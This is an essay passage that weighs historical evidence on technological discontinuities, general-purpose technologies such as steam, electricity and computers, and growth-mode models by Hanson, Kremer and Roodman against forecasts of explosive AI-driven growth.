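| Only the best part counts | 100 years |

The middle row is the least obvious. If one of a job's hundred steps becomes almost instant, the other 99 take as long as before, so the job is only about 1% faster. Most economic activity is probably closer to the first two rows than the third, which supports Hanson.

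The third row helps explain why AI Impacts found so many jumps. Records for the fastest crossing or the tallest building depend only on the best example, so one exceptional ship or tower moves the trend. The same would be true of AI if a single system could take over the work of all the others.

Averaging also reduces variation less when the parts share a cause of improvement, such as better computer chips. Suppose this cause accounts for 25% of the year-to-year variation in each part. A field with 100 parts then varies about half as much as a single part does, compared with a tenth as much if the parts were independent. Splitting the field into 10,000 parts makes almost no further difference, because the variation from the shared cause never averages out.

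In today's AI, where more computing power improves many abilities together, a sudden leap across all mental tasks would require a sudden leap in computing power or in how well developers use it. A reply to Sempere's survey estimated how large a leap in computing power could be. At the time, the biggest AI projects cost about $100 million. A secret trillion-dollar project could have spent ten thousand times as much, but computing power for AI was growing so fast that this would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead. A new method that made much better use of the same computers is harder to rule out, because it wouldn't require a huge budget.

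### Jumps in AI so far

Besides chess, AI Impacts examined one other AI trend, image recognition. In 2012 AlexNet, the neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, made far fewer errors than its rivals in a major contest. Its result was still less than ten years ahead of trend, although the trend covered only two years.

Years are an awkward unit for measuring jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI. When explosives took 500 years to double in power, a 1.4% improvement would have counted as a ten-year jump, but if an ability doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires about a thousandfold improvement. AI could therefore go a long time without a ten-year jump, and one project could still gain a lead of two or three years, which might matter a great deal.

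Several researchers have avoided this problem by comparing models' abilities with the computing power used to train them. Samir Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train it. David Owen (2024) found that predictions of scores on two broad collections of tests could be off by as much as 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Broad ability seems to improve fairly smoothly, but an error of that size could hide a substantial jump.

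Performance on single tasks is less predictable. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. Leaps from guessing to answering more than 90% of questions correctly were rare in studies published up to 2024. GPT-3 made one on a set of maths word problems, and GPT-4 made another on a test of whether it could judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. In both cases, the new model used roughly ten times as much computing power as the one before, so a model of intermediate size might have scored in between.

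Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many such leaps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem has ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. A model's score then rises sharply even if it improves gradually at the steps. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves about 11% of the problems. At 95% per step it solves about 60%, and at 99% about 90%.

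This explains the leap, but the leap still matters. Someone who hires an AI for a ten-step job cares whether the job gets done, and that measure does change abruptly. A smooth measure may also be easy to find only once we know which ability appeared.

### A jump or a faster trend

Suppose a technology has been improving by 2% a year, and then improves by 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64% in the next five years. The curve bends upwards without a break, but in the fifth year alone the technology improves as much as it would have in 25 years at the old rate. AI Impacts would record a jump unless its researchers had already decided that a faster trend had begun.

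AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI that improves itself "would not strictly be a discontinuity" because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. If the steps became fast enough, people would hardly notice the difference between this and a discontinuity. Progress that is smooth relative to computing power and research effort can also be sudden in calendar time if those inputs grow suddenly.

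Trends often sped up. Grace counted a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Explosives went from 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 to 5 million times by 1960, so their power doubled about every 18 months instead of every 500 years. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes in rate as a quick observation that needs checking, and some of it may come from the method, since a trend that speeds up quickly can register as a jump. But if the link holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

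The record therefore supports the first premise of the sceptical argument only in part. Large jumps are uncommon in any given decade, and rarer still in broad measures that many people are already trying to improve. A local takeoff would require a jump in that kind of measure. But the same record doesn't rule out a growth-rate transition.

Hanson (2022), in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, expects another transition even though he thinks innovation is smooth. In his view, innovation is smooth because it consists of many small improvements, but nearly all the increases in its *rate* came in four huge lumps: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Between these lumps, steady progress gave no sign that the rate was about to change. The AI Impacts results fit this view, at least for industry. Of the ten events behind the clearest jumps, one is the building of an Egyptian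 pyramid and the other nine happened after 1850, when the Industrial Revolution was well under way.

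## What general-purpose technologies did to economic growth

Sceptics also argue that even important technologies barely change the economy's growth rate. The best test cases are what economists call general-purpose technologies, because an invention that few industries use could hardly change national growth.

In "General Purpose Technologies 'Engines of Growth'?" (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes invention more worthwhile in the industries that use it. Those industries' inventions in turn make the technology more valuable. For example, cheap electric motors gave engineers a reason to design new machine tools, and the new tools increased the demand for electricity.

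In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 of them in all of history:

| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 1750 | the water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| 1750 to 1900 | the steam engine, the factory, railways, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine, electricity |
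| Since 1900 | the motor car, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet, biotechnology, nanotechnology |

Fourteen of the 24 technologies arrived after 1750. If each had permanently added half a percentage point to annual growth, rich economies would now be growing about seven percentage points a year faster than they did in 1750. They aren't, so most of them can't have had a lasting effect of that size on the growth rate, however much these technologies changed daily life.

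### Why the gains come late

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more of Britain's power than water did, and steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) attributes this slow adoption to the cost of steam power. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. High-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds, but they didn't pay in textile mills until engineers developed a better boiler in the 1840s. A horsepower cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

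Electricity was useful much sooner, but factories were laid out for steam. Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, yet by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The machines that needed the most power had to stand close to the shaft, whatever job they did. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, but kept the shafts and belts, gained little.

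The large gains came from giving every machine its own electric motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the energy this saved mattered less than the greater output factories got from the same labour and capital. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose markedly after the First World War, which *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes to factories built around electric power. In the 1920s, about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened, productivity grew faster than in the previous decade in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups.

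Economists took an interest in this history because of computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Paul David answered in *Computer and Dynamo* that economists had seen this before, and likened the computer to the electric generator.

#### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay comes from how statisticians measure productivity. Suppose a company with 100 employees sells £10 million of goods a year. It moves ten of them to reorganising the company around a new technology, and sales fall to £9 million. In the official figures, output per worker falls by 10%. But the ten have produced new procedures and trained colleagues, which may easily be worth the £1 million in lost sales. Statisticians mostly don't count these as investment. If the company later sells £12 million with the same staff, measured productivity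 jumps, but part of the gain is a return on the uncounted work.

Measured productivity therefore dips below the true figure and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this the "productivity J-curve" in 2021.

The J-curve is a reasonable explanation of a disappointing figure, but it's also a convenient one, since a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same at the start. Some general-purpose technologies also don't follow the curve. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey note in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that railways, iron steamships, lasers and biotechnology had no clear slowdown followed by a surge. The early theories that predicted this pattern did so because economists had built them to produce it. The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. For computers,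 it is about 25 years from the first microprocessor in 1971, but more than 40 from the first commercial machines.

### Measuring one technology's contribution

Economists estimate what a technology added to growth with a method called growth accounting. It starts by splitting up the growth in output per worker:

growth in output per worker = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker) + growth in total factor productivity

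Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured labour and capital don't explain. Better methods raise it, but so does anything the statisticians have missed.

We isolate one technology by taking only its share of each term. Crafts does this for British steam engines between 1870 and 1910 as follows.

1. Steam engines earned about 2.2% of national income, and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points a year from having more engines.
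2. After allowing for inflation, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00. Saving £3.90 on each of 9.66 million horsepower comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 points a year from having better engines.
3. Together they make 0.14 points a year.

The table groups railways with steam engines and compares them with US computers, software and telecoms equipment. Crafts takes the US figures from work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

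| Percentage points a year | From more equipment | From better equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Computing in the US, 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 |

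*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) finds that steam did almost nothing for British productivity during the classic Industrial Revolution and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt. An earlier version of the paper, which left out steamships, came to the same conclusion. Even cotton machinery owed little to steam at first, because inventors had developed all the major advances for other sources of power.

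Computers added much more to growth than steam did, and did so faster. US output per hour grew by 1.54% a year in the early 1990s and 2.43% in the late 1990s. Computing's contribution rose by 0.92 percentage points, slightly more than the whole 0.89-point increase. Computing's contribution was already larger in Solow's day than steam's had ever been. Crafts (2001) argues in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* that the real puzzle is why economists had expected so much from computers so soon.

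The comparison slightly favors computers, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. By Crafts's rough estimate, the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's contribution to growth. Subtracting that would still leave computing in the 1980s ahead of steam.

Two larger problems affect every row. The method leaves out spillovers, such as the gains from rearranging a factory, which were much of what made electricity valuable. It also doesn't measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology. If Victorian investors had not bought railway shares, they would have put at least some of the money into something else. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore thought that only the "better equipment" column should count. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth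 in Different Eras* (Crafts 2003) reports his estimate that the savings from moving freight by rail were worth no more than 4.7% of US output in 1890. That is roughly two years' growth, though many people thought railways had been essential to the country's development.

### The steady 2%

Income per person in the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier for most of the period, has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Charles Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016), puts the average at 1.8% before 1929 and 2.2% from then until 2007. At 2%, incomes double every 35 years and rise almost twentyfold in 150. Electricity, the car, the aeroplane, antibiotics and the computer all arrived during this time, yet their effects are hard to see on a graph of the long-run trend. Sceptics can argue that if AI is another technology of this kind, the obvious forecast is that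 growth will stay at about 2% a year.

Another possible reading of the same graph is that growth stayed at 2% only because new technologies kept arriving, since any one technology eventually runs out of easy improvements. Bekar and colleagues describe a computer model of an economy that works this way. When they stop new general-purpose technologies from arriving, firms keep improving the old ones for a while, but growth slows and finally stops. Growth picks up again when new ones arrive.

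We can run a rough version of this experiment with the American figures. Without computing's contribution, output per hour would have grown by about 0.6% a year in the late 1990s instead of 2.4%. If we follow Fogel and subtract only the gains from better equipment, it would have grown by about 1.7%. Either way, the loss is large. In *Productivity growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts similarly concludes that new technology let Britain absorb a rapidly growing population without a fall in living standards. A graph of living standards would show little change, even though the technology was making a great difference.

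On this reading, steady growth doesn't show that new technologies have little effect, but it also gives little support to people who expect an explosion in growth. If each new technology replaces the fading contribution of the last, then AI may take over from computers, and growth will stay near 2% or fall a bit less than it would have. The United States would benefit from that contribution, because its productivity growth has slowed. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by only 1.6% a year since.

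The two readings do justify different levels of confidence in the 2% rate. Forecasters can rely on it heavily if something holds growth near 2%. But if growth has been steady because large, unrelated contributions happened to offset one another's decline, one much larger contribution could break the pattern. In simulations reported by Bekar and colleagues, the effects of overlapping technologies usually cancel out in the national figures, but the effect of an unusually powerful one can be visible on its own. Nobody has a good theory of why the rate should be 2%, and the record begins only after industry had already raised growth well above its earlier rate.

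Steam is the technology people most associate with the Industrial Revolution, yet its measured contribution to growth before 1830 was 0.02 percentage points. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's *Economic Transformations* itself treats steam as a fairly minor factor, as Mokyr (2006) points out in his review. If steam was minor, the earlier count of two growth-changing technologies out of 24 was too high, because the second change in growth did not come from any single technology on the list. That supports the sceptic. But it also means that an observer in 1830 would have learned almost nothing from steam's measured effect about the change already under way in the British economy.

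### Doubts about the category

The argument from general-purpose technologies depends on the category being sound, and several economic historians doubt that it is. Mokyr asks why ships are on the list of such technologies when the screw, a part of almost every machine, is not. Alexander Field asks what rules out the felt-tipped pen, which has many uses but has done little for growth, and points out that the cotton gin did a great deal for growth with only one use. He also doubts that steam, electricity and computers have enough in common for us to learn about one from the history of another.

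Bekar and colleagues reply that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, whereas a pencil can do most of what a felt-tipped pen does. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject that test because nearly everything has some substitute. In the 1930s, for example, British gas and electricity companies competed hard to supply homes.

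In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent data to test whether electricity was as general a technology as people say. If it was, later inventors in many different fields should have built on electrical inventions. Moser and Nicholas counted how often patents granted between 1976 and 2002 cited patents from the 1920s. Electrical patents were unusually original, but the patents citing them came from a narrower range of fields than those citing chemical patents. Electrical patents also received fewer citations each, and the citations stopped sooner.

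This clever test probably measures the wrong thing. The inventor of a washing machine doesn't cite electricity, because everyone takes it for granted. Factory owners never patented many of the new layouts that produced the biggest gains. One of the most widely cited inventions in the data was an electric contact, which counted as chemistry because it used a new alloy.

The reply from Bekar and colleagues goes further than it needs to, however. They hold that historians can show that something is a general-purpose technology by finding all the defining features, but that a failure to find them can't show that it isn't one, since somebody might find them later. They also define the category without referring to economic growth. Lasers qualify, for instance, although they fitted so easily into existing businesses that they caused no visible disruption to the economy. Leaving growth out makes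 the definition tidy, but it also means that knowing AI is a general-purpose technology doesn't help us forecast whether growth will rise, fall or stay the same.

People still infer how a technology will affect growth from the fact that it is a general-purpose technology. Brainard (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy*, argues that AI looks like a general-purpose technology and could raise productivity growth for ten years or longer. Both claims may well be right, but the second needs its own evidence. A sceptic who expects 2% growth to continue because AI is a general-purpose technology makes the same inference in the other direction, and that inference looks much like a concept intuition.

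It is also hard to tell early on which technologies will become general-purpose. Biotechnology looked promising from the start, but computers and the internet surprised nearly everyone. Hydrogen fuel cells had many features of a general-purpose technology but never became efficient enough. This difficulty matters less for AI, because hundreds of millions of people already use it for all sorts of work, but the size of its effect is still uncertain.

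### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case for treating AI like earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the models improve very fast, because the pace depends on how quickly people and organisations change.

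Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often lump together. A laboratory trains a better model, other companies build products with it, customers try them, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. Each stage can move only so fast, and the last is the slowest, as it was when factories adopted electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into the number of users. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so little that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

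These are claims about causes, so they are better evidence than the word "normal". But they have a limit, which both men later explained. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect AI to advance explosively. The two groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until systems can do essentially all the mental work people do, and that such systems would *not* be normal if they arrived and spread in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether and when that will happen, and the history of electricity provides little evidence on either question.

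#### The cost of checking

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did. A spreadsheet can pass on a wrong number, but its arithmetic is reliable. An AI model can make convincing mistakes, so someone who knows the subject has to check its work. Frey calls the time spent checking the "verification tax" and subtracts it from the time AI saves.

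The burden of checking AI output varies with the work. In a large study of customer support, where the tasks were standard and the answers easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. But in a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI, partly because they spent time reviewing and correcting its output. The trial used tools from early 2025, and coding systems have improved greatly since then. Frey's general point still holds, but the size of the burden depends on how often the models are wrong and how much of the checking machines can do, and both can change.

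#### What the figures show

The productivity figures are easy to quote selectively. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported a claim that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. In May, Frey noted that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. He prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. On that measure, productivity grew by 0.2% over the year.

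Productivity growth varies by a percentage point or more from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology, so a single year's figure can't show whether AI is affecting it. The whole effect of computing in the 1980s was only 0.68 percentage points, and an AI effect of that size could be present now without being detectable.

So far, spending on AI has had a clearer effect on the economy than using it has. The biggest AI companies committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute says the AI boom supports the US economy through companies' heavy spending on data centres and equipment, and through rising share prices, which make shareholders feel richer and spend more. Both effects can occur even if AI has not yet made anyone more productive.

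Railways began in much the same way. Between 1830 and 1850 they added 0.14 percentage points a year to British productivity growth by giving workers more equipment, and only 0.02 by becoming more efficient. Over the next twenty years, the contribution from efficiency rose to 0.14. Heavy spending before much visible benefit is therefore quite ordinary for a technology that later proves its worth, but it is also ordinary for a bubble, and the investment figures can't show which one AI is. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that a boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive to justify the spending. They derive this figure from the spending itself, so it measures what investors hope for.

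### Whether slow gains tell the two views apart

Both sides expected the small gains so far, so these gains don't count in the sceptics' favour. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long delay while organisations adapt. People who expect explosive growth mostly think that it will start when machines can do nearly all of some important kind of work, and that growth may look ordinary until then.

Suppose, for illustration, that small gains by late 2026 had a 90% chance if AI is a normal technology and a 75% chance if it will eventually transform growth. Seeing small gains should then multiply the odds in favour of the normal view by 1.2, raising a 50% probability to about 55%. Small gains are strong evidence only against predictions that gains would be large by now.

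The size of AI's gains will be more informative than their date. Computing added about 1.8 percentage points a year at its peak, the most in the table. If AI adds one or two points a year in the 2030s, its effect will be typical of a very good general-purpose technology. If it adds five or ten, the record of earlier technologies will have been a poor guide. A small contribution would be strong evidence against an explosion only if machines could by then do most of the work that people do, because people who expect an explosion predict larger gains only under that condition.

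National output figures will also be slow to show the difference. Statisticians publish them months late and revise them for years, and the figures leave out much of what people get from a new product. By one estimate that Crafts cites, mobile phones were worth about $111 billion more to Americans in 1999 than they paid for them, and output figures don't include that. They would include almost none of the value of a free AI tutor.

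Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, accept that today's AI is a general-purpose technology and may follow a J-curve. They think the comparison fails when AI surpasses people at every kind of mental work. They think it also fails when AI does research, because its discoveries could then speed up further discoveries. Electricity and computers helped researchers a great deal, but people still had to come up with the ideas.

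## Growth-rate transitions from the first humans to industry

The steady 2% trend is only about 150 years old. Before that, the world economy almost always grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime, so the growth rate has changed at least once since the first humans, and probably twice. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks is based on those changes.

### Three growth modes

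*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, last revised in 2000) fits curves to world output over the past two million years. Most of its 54 data points come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who estimated ancient output from ancient population. Population is a rough guide to ancient output because most people lived close to subsistence.

Hanson described history as a series of *growth modes*, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly steady interval. By his figures, the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years of foraging. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took about 230,000 years.

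He also needed a way to join one mode to the next. In the version he preferred, if the old mode produces *x* and the new one *y*, total output is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger *a* makes the new mode take over abruptly, and an *a* near zero makes the change very gradual. The best fit had an *a* of 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson suggested that farming replaced foraging quickly because the two competed for land and labour, while industry took over gradually because farming and industry each made the other more productive. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

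| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 250 times |
| Industry, as observed | about 15 years | 4.7% | about 60 times |
| Industry, once complete | 6.3 years | 11.6% | about 145 times |

Industry has two rows because the fitted change is so gradual that it reached its midpoint only in 2020. On this reading, the 15-year doubling time is a blend of the old and new modes, and growth is still speeding up. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson says the world is slowly approaching industry's real doubling time of about six years.

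### Working out the next mode

If the next transition speeds up growth by as much as one of the last two, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to three months (a 60-fold speedup) or about three weeks (a 250-fold speedup). But Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum gives a month to a week, and his paper gives 2.3 to 1.3 weeks.

His figures are shorter mainly because he starts from a shorter doubling time. The paper divides 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by 145 and by 250. He doesn't show his working in the article, but dividing six years by 60 and by 250 gives about five weeks and just over one week, close to the article's range. If he did this, he mixed two sets of figures, because the 60 measures the change from 900 years to 15 and so belongs with the 15-year doubling time.

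The date of the next transition is much less certain than the speed. By Hanson's count, output doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. If growth modes last for similar numbers of doublings, the next transition should already have happened, in 1976 or 1996 by the paper's estimates. Hanson gets 2072 by assuming that industry will last for about 16 doublings, the number that the largest animal brains went through in an earlier era. Other versions of the calculation give dates as late as 2162.

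Hanson's forecast also changed as he worked on it. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to a mailing list, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay from the same month, he put the switch to faster growth about a century and a half away. In the draft of May 2000, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. He changed this to "could see" in the final version, which Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, and his abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode.

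In 2008, Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue at between a quarter and a half. That leaves at least even odds that it will continue, which is a lot of confidence to base on two speed-ups.

We can try the same method one transition earlier. Someone in 1700 who knew only about the 250-fold step from foraging to farming would have divided the farming-era doubling time of 909 years by 250 and forecast a new doubling time of 3.6 years. The world economy has never grown that fast, and the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about four. Someone who expected farming-era growth to continue would have been wrong by a factor of 60. The method seems to give a rough order of magnitude, provided that a transition happens at all.

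Hanson checked his own models by fitting them to the data up to 1900. The simpler one, which adds the modes together, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mostly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060. This is a respectable result, but the transition was well under way by 1900, and it is easier to predict how a transition will continue than that one will start.

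### One accelerating curve

Other researchers see the same history as a single curve that gets steeper, rather than a series of separate modes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

A curve can reach infinity on a particular date if its growth rate rises with its size. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to population, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. The total never passes 2,000 years, however many doublings follow. Since a population can't be infinite, the date is only an upper limit on how long the pattern can last.

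In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that growth accelerated because more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Until recently, better techniques mostly led to more people rather than richer ones, because populations grew until food was scarce again, and the extra people then had more ideas.

#### The idea production function

Economists describe the first half of this loop with an *idea production function*, an equation that relates the rate of new ideas to research effort and to the ideas already found. A common form is

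dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

*A* is the stock of ideas, *L* is the number of people looking for new ones, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, and lower if they get in each other's way. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the main effect is that people have already found the easy ones. When φ is 1, a fixed number of people can keep ideas growing at a constant percentage rate. When φ is below 1, that rate falls unless more people join the search.

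Kremer's simplest version sets both exponents to 1, so the growth rate of ideas is proportional to population. If population also rises in proportion to ideas, its growth rate is proportional to its own size, which gives von Foerster's curve.

Growth can accelerate under less generous assumptions too. If λ is 1 but φ is only 0.5, the growth rate of ideas would keep falling with a fixed population. But if the population grows in proportion to ideas, we can replace *L* with *A*, and the exponents add up to 1.5. The equation then has the same form as the one for a self-improving AI, and with an exponent of 1.5, the stock of ideas also grows without limit by a fixed date. So growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as long as new ideas lead to enough additional people to look for more.

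#### Kremer's isolated societies

Kremer also ran a test that didn't depend on the world totals. When the last ice age ended, rising seas covered the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. He assumed people in all these places had started with similar technology. If larger populations produce more ideas, technology should then have advanced faster in the places with room for more people.

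By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. The Old World also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The Tasmanians had simpler tools than the mainland Australians, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out.

This is better evidence than fitting another curve to the same data, because the theory predicted an order that could easily have come out differently. Still, there are only five cases, and the Old World had other advantages, such as more domesticable plants and animals. The theory also can't explain why industry began in Britain when China and India had far more people. Kremer could answer that ideas travelled across the whole Old World, but then his theory is little help in predicting where or when a transition will start.

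#### Roodman's model

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which Open Philanthropy published, adds chance to the growth curve. Most earlier models treated each departure from the curve as a separate error. In Roodman's model, chance events also affect later growth. For example, a plague that kills a third of the population leaves fewer people to have ideas in the next century.

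His equation sets the growth rate of output *y* at

s × y^B

Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, and output reaches infinity at a finite date if *B* is above zero. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the last. In his central projection, output reaches infinity in 2047.

Roodman reports two periods that the model fits badly. When he fits it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 is higher than the model predicts, by a margin that would occur about one time in ten if the model were right. Growth since about 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. Neither error is enough to reject the model, but both are what we would see if growth had jumped to a new rate and then stayed there.

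### The end of the acceleration

The slowdown is easy to see in a list of how long world output took to double. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* gives these figures, based on DeLong's estimates:

| Doubling completed in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The doubling after that took more than 20 years. If the earlier pattern had continued, it would have taken less than ten.

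People who favour the single curve have a good explanation for why growth departed from it. From the 1960s, population growth slowed because richer families were having fewer children. Extra output no longer produced extra people to have ideas, so the loop in Kremer's theory broke. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI workers could restore the loop, depending on how much of the work machines can take over. But this explanation means that the curve can't forecast anything by itself, because it describes how growth would behave if something took the place of the missing people.

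The slowdown is equally a problem for Hanson. His preferred formula implies that world output should have been growing by almost 6% a year in 2020, rising toward nearly 12%, but it has been growing by about 3%. The slower pace also changes his extrapolation. If output now doubles every 20 years, dividing that by 60 and 250 gives the next mode a doubling time of one to four months.

The date at which a single curve reaches infinity is even less stable. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that the date changes with the period used to fit the curve. Von Foerster's curve gave 2026, the one Hanson fitted for comparison gave 2004, and Roodman's gave 2047.

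In the essay *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (November 2026), Halperin thinks that growth forecasts depend on whether we anchor on the last 150 years or on the much longer record. Evidence about AI can help us choose between them. If growth stopped accelerating because higher output no longer produced more researchers, the useful evidence is whether AI can do research, which neither record shows.

### How much of the early record is guesswork

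All of these models use roughly the same figures for ancient times, and those figures are poor. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong calls his estimates guesses rather than numbers.

Estimates of the world's population in the year 1 run from about 170 million to about 300 million. If 300 million people were alive in the year 1000, the population grew by three quarters over the millennium under the low estimate and not at all under the high one. This range is no help to a model that depends on whether growth was already accelerating. DeLong calculated ancient output from population, so the output figures aren't independent evidence.

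In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined several sets of estimates, including recent archaeological ones that he believes economists hadn't analysed before. He found very little support for a long, steady acceleration. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thinks the most likely alternative is that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

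Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth was *proportional* to output, which means a *B* of exactly 1, while any value above zero still leads to infinity. The correction is fair, but data that can't support a *B* of 1 are unlikely to support 0.55 either. Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes, and that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may be no better than an informal argument.

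He also points out that a series of growth modes still leads to a singularity. If each mode lasts ten doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before, a mode with a two-week doubling time would be over in 20 weeks, the next in a day and a half, and the one after that in about 20 minutes. The two readings therefore differ more on how much warning we would get than on where growth is heading. Growth should speed up for decades beforehand if it follows a single curve, but it may look normal until shortly before the change if it comes in modes.

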